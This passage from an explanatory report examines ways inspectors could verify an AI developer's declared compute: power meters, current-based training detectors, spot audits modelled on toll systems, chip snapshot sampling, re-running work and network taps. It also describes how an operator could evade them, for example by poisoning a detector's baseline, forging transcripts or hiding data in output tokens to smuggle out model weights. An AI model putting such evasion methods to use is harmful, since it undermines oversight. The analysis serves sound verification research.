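| Also that hidden work resembles parts of a real language model | 0.071 | 265 | 715 |
| Also that the chip was in use throughout | 0.059 | 275 | 725 |

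Re-running the declared work on the inspector's hardware would show how much energy it uses. The range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ would then shrink to the difference between the inspector's chips and A's. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a difference of 0.05 pJ. That is reasonable for chips of the same model, since their measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2% or 3%. They did not test other models. With a difference of 0.2 pJ, their figure for chips from another maker, β would be about 0.54.

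The re-run is useful only if the inspector also knows the clock speed at which A's chips ran, because the voltage depends on it. Otherwise, β stays at about 1. A power meter cannot show the clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of measuring it is ready yet. An antenna near the chips might detect the clock speed from their electromagnetic emissions. The inspector would also need to know where the chips kept their data.

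The last two rows rest on assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip, neither of which the inspector can observe with the meter. For the third row, Kimpson and colleagues measured one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, in two configurations. The lower of the two measurements was 2.53 pJ per operation, five times the figure for multiplying zeros. The final row excludes the overhead of a cold, unused chip, which reduces the uncertainty from 41.2 to 31.3 watts.

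The assumption about hidden work has the largest effect on A. Putting 2.53 pJ into the formula, without any re-running, gives a worst case of about 0.40. A would then have to enter at least 189 units, and the total of 639 would trigger the review. So the meter may be more useful against real training than the headline figure suggests. But Kimpson and colleagues stress that 2.53 pJ is not a minimum for all useful computation, and a determined operator would look for computation that uses less energy.

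In principle, the basic energy test could keep A's figure private. The test sets a limit on energy use, equal to a fixed multiple of the declared operations plus a constant. If the meter signed commitments to its readings, A could add them up as an electricity customer does and use a range proof to show that the total was within the limit. Re-running the work would be harder to keep private, because the inspector's hardware would need the actual programs and data.

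### How far the A100 figures can be trusted

The main energy ranges come from a single A100. Kimpson and colleagues used seven cards in total, including those in the additional tests, all of the same model. The formula also applies to other chips, but s, b and γ would have to be measured again for each one.

Kimpson and colleagues also relied on a counter on the chip itself for their energy readings. That is sensible in an experiment with a cooperative operator, but an outside meter is supposed to make it unnecessary. The chips' power sensors have known faults. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), a study of more than 70 NVIDIA graphics chips, found that the sensors in the A100 and H100 sample power during only 25% of the running time. Kimpson and colleagues used the energy counter instead of these sensors and kept each test steady for about a second and a half, which should limit this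 error, but NVIDIA does not document whether the counter has the same gaps.

A real meter on the supply cable would not rely on the chip's sensors, but it would also measure the power used for cooling and the power lost in conversion. Both would make the overhead less certain and increase β.

Kimpson and colleagues also could not control the clock speed, because their computing service did not allow it. During the tests of energy per operation, the speed stayed within 3% of a central value. An operator in its own building could vary the speed much more, and the voltage with it. The true range of energy per operation is therefore probably wider than 1.10 to 2.19 pJ, which would again make β higher.

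Other simplifications make β too high. γ comes from published peak rates, but the A100 in the tests performed only 1.25 times as many operations per second in the 8-bit format as in the 16-bit one. Using the measured rates would lower the worst case from 1.16 to 0.91.

Kimpson and colleagues have no formula yet for a site with many chips. An operator could divide the declared work among the chips in different ways, and this would change the limit. The totals for A's 100,000 chips in the table above are therefore only illustrations.

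### Recognising the kind of work from the current

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether an inspector could tell from a chip's supply current that it was running something its operator had not declared. The method looks for unfamiliar patterns in the current and does not estimate the amount of computation.

Kimpson clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200, a newer chip than the A100, and collected 23.4 hours of recordings. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of the permitted work, which was inference and idling, so the model needed no examples of training workloads. It then flagged any five-second window of current that differed too much from those recordings.

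The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a separate test of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. That median excludes 47 episodes that began while an earlier alarm was still active. All 188 episodes used the same kind of disguise.

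The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. It ran inference for less than half an hour, which is too little to rule out a rate as high as six false alarms an hour while the chip is serving users. The experiment also used only one chip and a very small model, with 168 million parameters. A company serving many large models would have to supply recordings of far more kinds of work.

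Those recordings are the weak point of the method, because the inspector makes them on the operator's chip. If a permitted activity is missing from them, the mistake is usually obvious. When Kimpson left out idling, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time. But if training runs during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarms on permitted work, so the inspector sees no sign of the mistake.

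Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 windows of permitted work. Adding just 18 windows of training to that data stopped the monitor from detecting the hidden run that most resembled inference. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording of permitted work and later test the monitor with training of their own. Ordinary training would not be an adequate test, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of it after the 18 windows were added.

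Other studies support the idea that training has a recognisable pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of an H200's current and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the same distinction across a whole facility. During training, many chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which produces a regular rhythm in the power. In simulated power traces, their method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, and at least 87% over a day against the most effective disguise tested. The method still needs testing in a real data centre.

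Such high detection rates are consistent with a β of 1.16 because the two calculations use different information. The β bound uses only the total energy over a period, while Kimpson's monitor uses only the moment-to-moment changes in power. Its probe cannot register a steady current, and its measurements do not include the strength of the signal, so the monitor could not calculate the energy used even if r were known exactly.

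The methods would also catch different lies. If Kimpson's method works on large clusters, it should raise an alarm when A trains a model on chips that it declared for inference. But if A declares that all its chips are training and reports 10% utilisation when the true figure is 40%, the permitted recordings must include training, so the monitor would probably not raise an alarm. The inspector would then have to rely on the total energy.

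## Road tolls: catching false reports with random roadside checks

A power meter covers every chip connected behind it but sets only a loose limit on what the chips computed. In a spot audit, an inspector instead checks a few randomly chosen entries of a report closely against independent evidence. The operator can't tell in advance which entries will be checked, so it risks being caught on any false one. Three research systems for road tolls, published in 2009, 2010 and 2011, combine spot audits with figures that stay hidden.

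A government that charges by road and time of day needs to know what each driver owes, but a full list of trips would reveal a good deal about the driver's life. In all three systems, the driver's own equipment calculates the monthly fee, and the authority doesn't learn which trips it covers. Drivers could cheat much as operator A does, by switching the device off on a toll road, reporting a cheaper route or applying the wrong price. Cryptographic proofs show that the fee matches the trip record, and the authority uses roadside cameras to check whether the record is true.

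### Two ways to prove a toll

In *VPriv*, by Popa, Balakrishnan and Blumberg, each driver chooses a long list of random tags at registration and sends the authority cryptographic commitments to those tags. As the car moves, its device uploads points, each with a time, a place and one of the tags. The points arrive anonymously among those of many other drivers, so the authority can price each point without knowing whose it is. At the end of the month, the authority sends out the priced list. The driver's software adds up the prices of its own points, reports the total and proves in several rounds that the total is correct.

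In each round, the software shuffles the list, encrypts the tags with a secret function and commits to the prices. The authority then picks one of two tests at random:

- The software reveals the function and the prices, and the authority checks that it scrambled the list honestly.
- The software reveals its own tags in encrypted form. The authority finds them in the scrambled list, multiplies the matching price commitments and checks that the product opens to the reported total, as with an electricity bill.

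The driver committed to the function and the encrypted tags at registration, so the driver cannot change them now. The authority runs only one of the two tests in each round, because the two answers together would reveal which points belong to the driver. A false total will fail at least one of the tests, so the authority has at least an even chance of catching it in each round. Ten rounds, each with a new function, raise the chance to 99.9%.

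A driver who had switched the device off could still pass the proof, so the authority also needs its own observations. Hidden cameras or police cars record a number plate, a time and a place. The driver must then produce an uploaded point close to that time and place, with a tag from the original list. A driver who uploaded nothing near that time and place has no such point and cannot claim someone else's.

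With 2,000 tags and 10,000 priced points, ten rounds took about 100 seconds per car on an ordinary computer of the time. Popa and colleagues estimated that 30 processor cores could serve a million cars. A later paper by Popa, Blumberg and colleagues, *Privacy and Accountability for Location-based Aggregate Statistics*, covers statistics over many devices' locations instead of individual bills. These statistics are closer to a compute total.

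In *PrETP*, Balasch, Rial and colleagues criticise VPriv for needing an anonymity network and for leaving the authority with a database of points that tracking software might join up into trips. In their system, the trip data stays on the car's device, which divides each trip into segments of, say, one kilometre. For each segment, the device sends a randomised hash of the place and time, an additive commitment to the price, and a proof that the price appears in the official tariff. It signs the whole message. The toll company checks the fee against the product of the price commitments. If a camera has photographed the car, the device must open the one segment that matches the photograph, and the company compares that segment's price with the tariff.

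The tariff proof also rules out negative prices, which an earlier proposal by de Jonge and Jacobs did not. A few photographs would almost certainly miss a single road segment with a negative price.

Balasch and colleagues built a prototype device for about $500. At the highest security level they tested, it needed 33 minutes to process a one-hour, 24 km drive, so it could process the data in real time. At the lowest level, a typical month's data came to less than 2 megabytes.

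### Committing before the sample is known

A driver who learned which three segments the cameras had covered before sending in the month's record could include those three, leave out the rest and pass every check. The authority therefore has to receive the commitments before it reveals what it will check. Drivers must also not find out where the cameras are, because the cameras take their photographs during the month, before the driver has committed to a record.

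Meiklejohn, Mowery and colleagues point out in *The Phantom Tollbooth* that VPriv and PrETP reveal camera locations, because both systems tell drivers where a camera saw them so that they can open the right commitment. Drivers already share the locations of speed cameras online. If the toll cameras don't move, a large group could map them from a few months of audits without any member paying a fine. They could then leave every road segment without a camera out of their reports.

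Their own system, Milo, keeps most of PrETP but lets the authority open a segment's price commitment without telling the driver which segment it is checking. It uses identity-based encryption, in which any piece of text can serve as a public key. For each segment, the device encrypts the opening of the price commitment, using the segment's place and time as the public key. Only the device can produce the matching decryption keys. The authority must request the key for the place and time of its photograph without revealing either.

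It does so by blinding the request. Let H be a hash of the place and time, x the device's secret and X = g^x a public number. The authority picks a random r and sends

H · g^r

The device raises the authority's request, H · g^r, to the power x and returns H^x · X^r. The authority divides by X^r to get the key, H^x. The request reveals nothing to the device because the random factor g^r makes all requests look alike. Milo runs two copies of this exchange in parallel, which makes its security easier to prove.

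The authority then tries the key on every encrypted segment. If one opens, the authority checks its price, and if none opens, the driver left the segment out. The device answers only a fixed number of requests, perhaps ten a month. The authority always makes the full number, using dummy requests where needed, so drivers don't learn how often a camera recorded them.

One check took 10 to 56 seconds, depending on the number of segments. Meiklejohn and colleagues estimated the computing cost at a third of a cent to two cents per driver per month. For the 1.8 million vehicles in San Diego County, that comes to $72,000 to $432,000 a year.

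Milo cannot always keep the cameras secret, since drivers may see them. A driver who contests a fine is also entitled to the photograph, so a large group might profit from incurring a few fines on purpose to learn where the cameras are. Secrecy also makes it easier for the authority to abuse the system by asking about places where it has no camera. Hoepman and Huitema had raised this objection to VPriv and PrETP, warning that a government could use such questions to identify whistleblowers. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a civil-liberties group audit a sample of the authority's requests and demand the camera record behind each one.

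### The chance of catching a false entry

Suppose A keeps a ledger with one entry for each of its 100,000 chips. It commits to every entry, and the product of the commitments serves as the commitment to its total. After that, an inspector draws n entries at random and checks them. If the ledger has N entries and d of them are false, there are C(N, n) possible samples, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N. Of these samples, C(N − d, n) contain only true entries. The chance P of drawing at least one false entry is therefore

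P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

If n entries are checked at random from a much larger ledger of N entries, d of them false, the chance of picking at least one false entry is very close to 1 − (1 − d/N)^n. If 1% of the entries are false, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, while 10 checks give about 10%. For the same share of false entries, the length of the ledger hardly matters, so 300 checks would work about as well on ten million entries.

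| False entries | Units hidden if A enters zero for them | 10 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (0.1%) | 0.3 | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 3 | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 10,000 (10%) | 31 | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 52,000 (52%) | 162 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The last row shows roughly the smallest lie of this kind that avoids the review, and ten checks would almost certainly expose it. Lies as small as 1% matter only when the true total is within about 3 units of the threshold.

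These odds hold only if every entry has a range proof, for the same reason that PrETP needs its tariff proof. Without range proofs, A could bring its total down to 78 with a single entry of about minus 233, and 300 checks would have only a 0.3% chance of drawing it. If no entry can be negative, each false one hides at most one chip's work, so A has to falsify thousands of entries. A ledger organised by job would lose this protection. One large training run could account for most of A's compute but fill only one entry in 10,000, and 300 checks would have a 3% chance of drawing it.

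Popa and colleagues apply similar reasoning to driving time. If a driver has a chance p of meeting a check in any minute, the chance of meeting at least one in m minutes is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p = 1/500, their formula gives a cheat a 95% chance of meeting a check after about 1,496 minutes, not the 598 they state, which fits p = 1/200. Their conclusion that a cheat would rarely get through a month still holds, but only just, because 1,496 minutes is about 25 hours and they put an average month's driving at 28 hours.

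Popa and colleagues also tested the idea on a year of location data from 27 limousines, mostly around Boston. They placed simulated police cars at random among the busiest 1% of road segments, and 20 cars observed about 90% of 4,826 one-day trips. They acknowledge that the result is weaker evidence about ordinary drivers. A cheat who kept to quiet roads would also have met fewer checks.

For San Diego County, Meiklejohn and colleagues calculated the chance that a driver who covers 1,000 miles a month would meet an audit vehicle on 2,800 miles of road. The chance is 30% with one vehicle, 51% with two and 99% with thirteen. They estimated that each vehicle would cost $82,500 a year, or about $1.1 million for thirteen. Milo could use hidden fixed cameras at $10,000 each, for a total of at most about $560,000.

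But the calculation assumes that people drive at random. A commuter who drives the same 20-mile route fifty times a month also covers 1,000 miles, yet the chance that any of thirteen fixed cameras is on that route is only about 9%. A compute inspector who always monitored the same racks would have the same problem.

### How large a fine has to be

If A gains G from a false report and pays a fine F when caught, cheating doesn't pay as long as

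P · F > G

Popa and colleagues use this condition with G as the most a driver could save in tolls over the period. With 1% of entries false and 10 checks, the fine F must be more than ten times G. A could lie for about ten quarters on average before an inspector caught it, so one fine has to outweigh the gains from all those quarters. With 300 checks, F only needs to be about 5% larger than G.

A very large fine is a poor substitute for more checks. Popa and colleagues cite research on law enforcement which suggests that penalties deter people only if they see a real chance of being caught. The authority must also be able to collect the fine. Most drivers could pay ten times their monthly toll, but a lead in AI might be worth more to A than A could pay, and a government that runs its own chips may refuse to pay anything. These limits matter less in the running example, because A has to falsify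 so many entries that even ten checks make P almost 1. A fine slightly larger than the gain would then be enough, if the inspector can recognise a false entry.

Honest mistakes complicate the choice of penalty. If one entry in 1,000 is wrong by accident, 300 checks will find at least one error in 26% of honest ledgers. An agreement could impose penalties only when the checks find two or more errors. That would reduce false accusations to about 4% of honest ledgers, but it would also lower the chance of catching a ledger with 1% false entries from 95% to 80%. VPriv makes a similar allowance for points that get lost on the way to the authority.

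### Applying spot audits to operator A's ledger

The cryptography would be practical. At the speed that Balasch and colleagues measured for their highest security level, one desktop computer from 2010 could verify 100,000 entries in under two hours. A fair draw is also easy to arrange. The inspector and A can each commit to a random number, reveal both and use the sum to select the entries, so that neither can control the choice. If they make a new draw every quarter, A learns nothing useful from earlier ones. Even so, with ten checks a quarter, A could falsify 1% of its entries for a whole year and have a 67% chance of escaping detection.

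Checking whether a drawn entry is true is much harder. A photograph of a car shows where it was and when, and the tariff then gives the exact price. There is no comparable way to convert an observation of a running chip into FLOP. If A enters zero for a chip, evidence that the chip was busy is enough to show that the entry is false. But A could instead report a quarter of the true figure for every chip, which also produces an entry of 78. Every line of the ledger would then be false, so according to the formula the first check would be certain to detect a false line, but only if the inspector could tell 10% utilisation from 40%.

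If each check has a chance q of exposing a false entry, P falls to about 1 − (1 − q·d/N)^n. For a uniform understatement, d equals N, so 60 checks would still give 95% with q at 5%. If the inspector can confirm only that a chip exists and is switched on, q is zero and no number of checks helps. The 95% figure also assumes that checks fail independently. A power reading that cannot separate 10% from 40% on one chip will probably fail in the same way on the next, so 60 such readings might be little more useful than one.

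Once the quarter is over, nobody can observe what a chip did in its second week, so the inspector needs evidence from that week. Drivers don't notice a hidden camera, but A would notice an inspector in its data hall and could record the right figures only for the chips under observation. The inspector might instead put sealed recorders on all the racks and open a random few after A has committed to its ledger, or re-run a sample of the declared work later from saved data.

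More frequent commitments would also limit what A could rewrite. Meiklejohn and colleagues considered having cars send each segment as they drove it, but rejected the idea because the transmissions would reveal when people were out. A data centre runs day and night, so hourly commitments would reveal very little.

The checks themselves reduce A's privacy somewhat. An inspector who sees 300 randomly chosen entries can estimate A's total by multiplying their average by the number of chips. If entries typically differ from the average by half that average, the estimate would be off by only about 3%. A zero-knowledge proof would not prevent this, because the inspector has to find out what the chips really did to check the entries. Inspectors would therefore have to keep their findings from the regulator and A's competitors unless they found a violation.

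Checks that draw chips from the ledger cannot find chips that A left out of it. If A lists only 25,000 chips and reports each one correctly, every check succeeds and A's entry is again 78. Toll authorities can catch omissions because a camera first records a car on the road, and the driver then has to find the matching entry. An inspector could likewise choose random positions in A's data halls and ask for the ledger entry of the chip at each one. Three out of four chips would have no entry, and the chance of ten choices all landing on listed chips is about one in a million. This works only in halls that the inspector knows about and can enter, and only if the machines there are the ones that A really uses.

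## Sampling chips and re-running declared work

A spot audit of operator A's ledger needs evidence of what each chip was doing weeks earlier. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the chips' firmware collect this evidence as they run. The proposal is meant to catch training runs above an agreed size, not to check a total, but a hidden run is also a likely reason for a total that is far too low.

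### Snapshots, transcripts and a chip directory

While a model trains, each chip's memory holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At random moments, the firmware would pause the chip, copy those weights to the operator's storage and compute a hash of them. The hash would stay on the chip in memory that only the firmware can write to, or go to a server the inspector trusts. The moments would be random because an operator who could predict them could load harmless weights just before each one.

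For every run, the operator keeps a training transcript containing the settings and random seed, the training data in order, and checkpoints (copies of all the model's weights saved during training). At first the inspector receives only hashes of the transcript. The data and settings almost entirely determine the weights, so a transcript of a different run should not reproduce the weights that the chip logged.

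Governments would also keep a directory of who owns each chip, starting from the few factories that can make such chips. Inspectors would pick chips from the directory at random, then visit them or have them sent to a neutral site. They would check that each chip is real and not a dummy with a copied serial number, read its hashes, and look for signs of tampering. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access can defeat a chip's security, but expects most such attacks to leave visible damage.

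Although a snapshot does not measure FLOP, A has to produce the transcript to explain it, and the inspector can then calculate the compute of the whole run from the size of the model and the amount of data. If A had used its hidden 233 units on one secret run, a single chip's log could expose all of them, whereas a false entry in a chip-by-chip ledger exposes the work of only one chip.

### How many chips to sample

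The inspector must draw a chip that both took part in the run and logged a snapshot of it. For a chance p of doing so, the number of chips to sample in each round of inspections is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a·T·C))·(1 − e^(−f·T_m)))] · T_m / T

H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip can perform in a day, and T is the length of the run in days. H/(a·T) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time, and dividing it by C, the number of chips the operator owns, gives the share of the fleet those chips make up. The chips log f snapshots a day on average and inspection rounds take place every T_m days, so the chance that a chip logs at least one snapshot between rounds is 1 − e^(−f·T_m). The last factor spreads the samples over all the rounds that fall within the run. The rest of the reasoning is the same as for spot checks on a ledger.

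Shavit calculates how many samples are needed for a 90% chance of detection within 30 days, assuming each chip is an H100 that logs a snapshot every ten days on average. The results match the formula for a run that lasts a year. The last three models in the table are projections.

| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed for a one-year run | Samples a year from 1,000 chips | From 100,000 chips | From 10 million chips |
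|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 19 | 132 | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

A has 100,000 chips. To catch a run of about 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would sample 771 chips a year, or about 63 every 30 days. For a run the size of GPT-3's, they would have to check almost a quarter of the fleet every year.

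A snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped the run there. The guarantee so covers only runs of at least 2H, in which the second half leaves incriminating snapshots. A's hidden 233 units would qualify if the limit H were 116 units or less. Even at full speed, a 90-day run of that size needs about 30,000 chips, and about 99% of them would log a snapshot in the second 45 days. Seven chips drawn after the end of the quarter would have a 91% chance of including at least one of these. At A's real utilisation of 40%, the run would occupy about 75,000 chips and be even easier to find.

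These small numbers depend on every chip running the logging firmware, which is unrealistic for now. Many chips sold before 2023 lack the necessary security features. Chips used for training also run other heavy computations, such as climate models, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. Until it can, Shavit would exempt some of each operator's chips, so the guarantee would hold only for the chips the operator lets inspectors monitor. A could put its secret run on the exempt ones.

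Several operators could also contribute a few chips each to a shared run. Inspectors can counter this by treating all the chips in the world as one fleet, but they then need many more samples. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that they would need to sample about 232,000 a year to detect runs of 10^25 FLOP. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an estimate that NVIDIA alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, so the world's stock may already exceed 10 million, and the number of inspectors would have to grow in proportion.

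### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting starts from the capacity of the whole fleet instead of looking for particular runs. At full speed, A's chips could have performed 778 units in the quarter. A reports 78, leaving 700 to explain. Some of the gap is ordinary inefficiency, since no operator keeps its chips at their peak rate for 90 days.

To allow for this, one method in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* converts the declared work into chip-hours, each of which is one chip running for one hour:

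chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilisation)

A's 100,000 chips had 216 million chip-hours available in the quarter. The number of chip-hours left unexplained depends heavily on the utilisation the inspector assumes.

| Assumed utilisation | Unexplained if A reports 78 | Unexplained if A reports 311 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 108 million | None |
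| 40% | 162 million | None |
| 60% | 180 million | 72 million |

Assuming high utilisation makes cheating harder to hide, but at 60% even an honest report of 311 leaves a third of the time unexplained, while a low assumption lets A's false report through. The figure is hard to choose because utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests starting from the best utilisation others have achieved on similar work, and helping operators who fall short of it to improve.

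If the inspector settles on 40%, the 162 million unexplained chip-hours equal the time that the hidden 233 units took. A could claim that its declared jobs ran slowly, which the inspector could test by re-running part of a job and timing it. If the agreement counts only training, A could say that the chips were serving users, but it would then have to produce the requests and answers. A could also say that the chips were idle.

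### Why idle time is the hard claim

A finished job has results that someone else can recompute. An idle chip has none, so the inspector has to establish that nothing happened.

A could attribute a low total to ordinary hardware failures and slow restarts. Cankaya and colleagues take a rate of one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours from Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips. At that rate, a job that used all of A's chips would stop about once every half hour of running time. If each restart took 90 minutes, the chips would be idle for 75% of the quarter, and 78 units would be the true figure. Restarts that slow would be poor engineering, but A keeps the logs that record them and could falsify them.

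One version of compute accounting in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* avoids the problem by assuming that the operator claims to have run its chips almost continuously. An agreement could make this a rule by counting every unexplained hour as an hour of typical use. A's entry would then be 311 whatever A said about restarts. An operator whose chips had been idle would have too much compute counted, and would need the same kind of exemption as under a minimum entry in Prio.

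Evidence for idleness is strongest when the chips have no power. The same report proposes meters on the units that distribute power to each server, so that an inspector could count only the hours when a server was on. Idleness is harder to show for a chip that is switched on and waiting, because uncertainty about its idle power leaves room for some hidden work. The report also describes a counter in the chip that would rise with every clock cycle the chip ran without approved firmware. A's claim would be credible if the counter had not moved, the approved firmware had logged no work, and A had not tampered with the chip.

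### Re-running a sample of the work

Accounting also assumes that the declared jobs are real. Re-running them all would take as much compute as the original work, so Shavit builds on proof of learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021. The inspector picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints from the transcript, loads the earlier one in each pair and trains it on the listed data for the listed number of steps. The result should be close to the later checkpoint.

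Re-running 1% of A's 311 units would keep about 1,000 of the inspector's chips busy for a quarter at A's utilisation. The operator also has to store the checkpoints, which may take up terabytes each, and loses some time whenever its chips pause for a snapshot. Shavit thinks operators would accept a total overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

The work would take place in a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have secured and that has no outside connection. The cluster would take in A's programs and data and output little more than a verdict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls shared infrastructure of this kind "a tall order".

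Random re-runs can miss a carefully edited transcript. Suppose A cut three quarters of a training run out of the middle of its record and presented what was left as one continuous run of 78 units. Every remaining segment would be genuine except the one at the join, which a random sample would probably miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends running a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as checking for a sudden jump in the weights. The logs on the chips would also help, since a snapshot from the missing part would match nothing in the transcript.

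Other forgeries are harder to rule out. Researchers have published attacks that defeat the original proof of learning. An operator under inspection is also better placed than the forger Jia and colleagues considered, because it knows the true history of the run and may be willing to use more compute to forge a false one than the original run took. It could, for instance, submit a program that appears to train a model but copies in finished weights hidden in the data.

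To make forgery harder, an agreement could require the operator to use a random starting point that the inspector can confirm, and to log a hash of the settings and data on the chips before training begins. The operator would then have to commit to its declared settings and data before it knew which weights the chips would record. This does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data during the run, because that data cannot be hashed in advance. No one has yet proved that any method makes forgery impractical.

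### Results that do not repeat exactly

Re-running also requires repeatable results. Chips round off numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions can change from run to run, so the results of two identical training runs gradually diverge. The inspector has to accept a small difference, and a cheat can try to stay within that margin. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating in some training experiments, but the choice of hardware also matters.

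Inference is easier to repeat. Cankaya and colleagues report that a re-run can already match the original bit for bit if the hardware, the low-level software and the number of requests processed together are all the same. They also cite a 2026 report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on software that gives the same results regardless of which requests the chips process together, apparently with little loss of speed. The operator still has to log these conditions for every job, and the inspector needs either the same type of chip or an exact simulation of it.

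Inspectors could also be misled when they time a re-run to test a claim of slow work. Matching outputs prove that the job could have produced them, but not how long it took on A's chips. A may have padded the program with calculations that don't affect the result, and declared them without performing them. Inspectors would have to look for padding in the code, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers this the hardest to counter of the tricks for inflating declared work.

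### Fingerprinting the traffic

A could falsify its records more easily if it could write them after the quarter had ended. It might, for example, invent millions of conversations with users to explain its 162 million chip-hours. Cankaya and colleagues propose network taps that would prevent this by hashing everything that enters or leaves the data centre. The inspector receives each hash immediately and notes the time, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility that can re-run the work. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

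The design needs no processor that both sides trust. Passive splitters in the optical fibre copy the light, so each side can watch what the other side's equipment sends without being able to change it. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs.

An invented conversation would fail the check because no matching data left the building at the time. A claim that chips were idle is harder to check. Training can run for weeks with hardly any outside traffic, so a quiet connection is consistent with both idle chips and a secret run. Cankaya and colleagues say that their taps do not directly prevent hidden work but are meant to stop its results from getting out.

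Even that depends on repeatable results. If a re-run has to tolerate small differences in a model's answers, the operator can hide about 0.1 bits in each token of output. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is about 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A's cluster is half that size and would take less than five days. These are worst cases, which assume that every chip serves users and that A controls all the answers. Exact reproducibility would remove most of the room for hiding data this way.

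The proposal also assumes that data can leave the building only through the monitored cables. Nobody has tested the complete device, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, but a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans traffic at that speed.

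### Auditing what cloud companies provide

Avellar and Grunewald propose a compute provisioning audit that needs no new hardware and would show how much compute a cloud company supplied to each customer. The audit would be useful if the United States sold chips to foreign cloud companies on condition that they limit the compute they supply to certain customers. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud.

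The cloud company collects its billing records, its allocation logs showing which customer had which chips and when, and usage metrics such as utilisation or power. For each customer, it applies the same formula as in A's own report. It adds up the customer's jobs, compares the total with the chip-hours it billed, and reports the result twice a year to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor.

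The cloud company does all four steps itself. Comparing the result with billed hours can catch a careless mistake, but both figures come from the same company. If the company cannot measure utilisation, it may use a default value. A default of 40% would make it harder for A to lie, because A's full chip-hours would then give 311, and A would have to falsify the hours as well. But A could avoid the default by supplying its own measurement of 10%. If A trains its own models on its own chips, there may be no customer and no bill to compare.

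Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit's effectiveness as "Medium", meaning it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade it. A customer could, for example, spread its work over several cloud companies, so the companies would probably need to share information. Avellar and Grunewald did not test the audit, so the rating reflects their judgement.

### What the auditor sees

Each method leaves some of the evidence in the operator's hands, and most of them reveal something that secure aggregation would have hidden.

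| Method | What A supplies | What comes from elsewhere | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sampling | Training transcripts | Hashes logged by firmware; the chip directory | Size of A's fleet; whether the sampled runs broke a rule |
| Compute accounting | Declared jobs; reasons for idle time | Number of chips; metered hours; assumed utilisation | A's chip-hours and total compute |
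| Re-running | Programs, data and checkpoints | Results of the re-run | A verdict, if the work stays in a trusted cluster |
| Traffic fingerprints | The data behind each hash | Hashes and their times | The hashes and a verdict |
| Provisioning audit | Logs, bills, metrics and the calculation | Nothing, unless the auditor obtains it separately | Compute used by each customer |

The provisioning audit reveals the most, because it breaks A's total down by customer. Avellar and Grunewald call it only "relatively invasive", their label for checks without ongoing access to proprietary operational data. But twice-yearly reports of every large customer's compute, with bills attached, seem closer to their highest category, which includes access to sensitive information about a company's operations.

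If one auditor received such reports from all four operators, it could add them up without cryptography. Secure aggregation would then hide the figures only from everyone else, which could still be useful. Each operator could choose a different auditor from an approved list, and A's auditor could sign a commitment to A's figure of 311 after confirming it. The aggregation servers would accept only shares that matched a signed commitment. The regulator and A's competitors would learn the total of 761, but only A and its auditor would know A's figure.

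A could also keep the figure from its auditor if a trusted cluster did the accounting and reported only whether the unexplained remainder was small enough. A would have to give the cluster all its declarations, including details of its models and customers, and the chip directory would still show how many chips A owned.

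## Staged servers at an inspection: the Super Micro case

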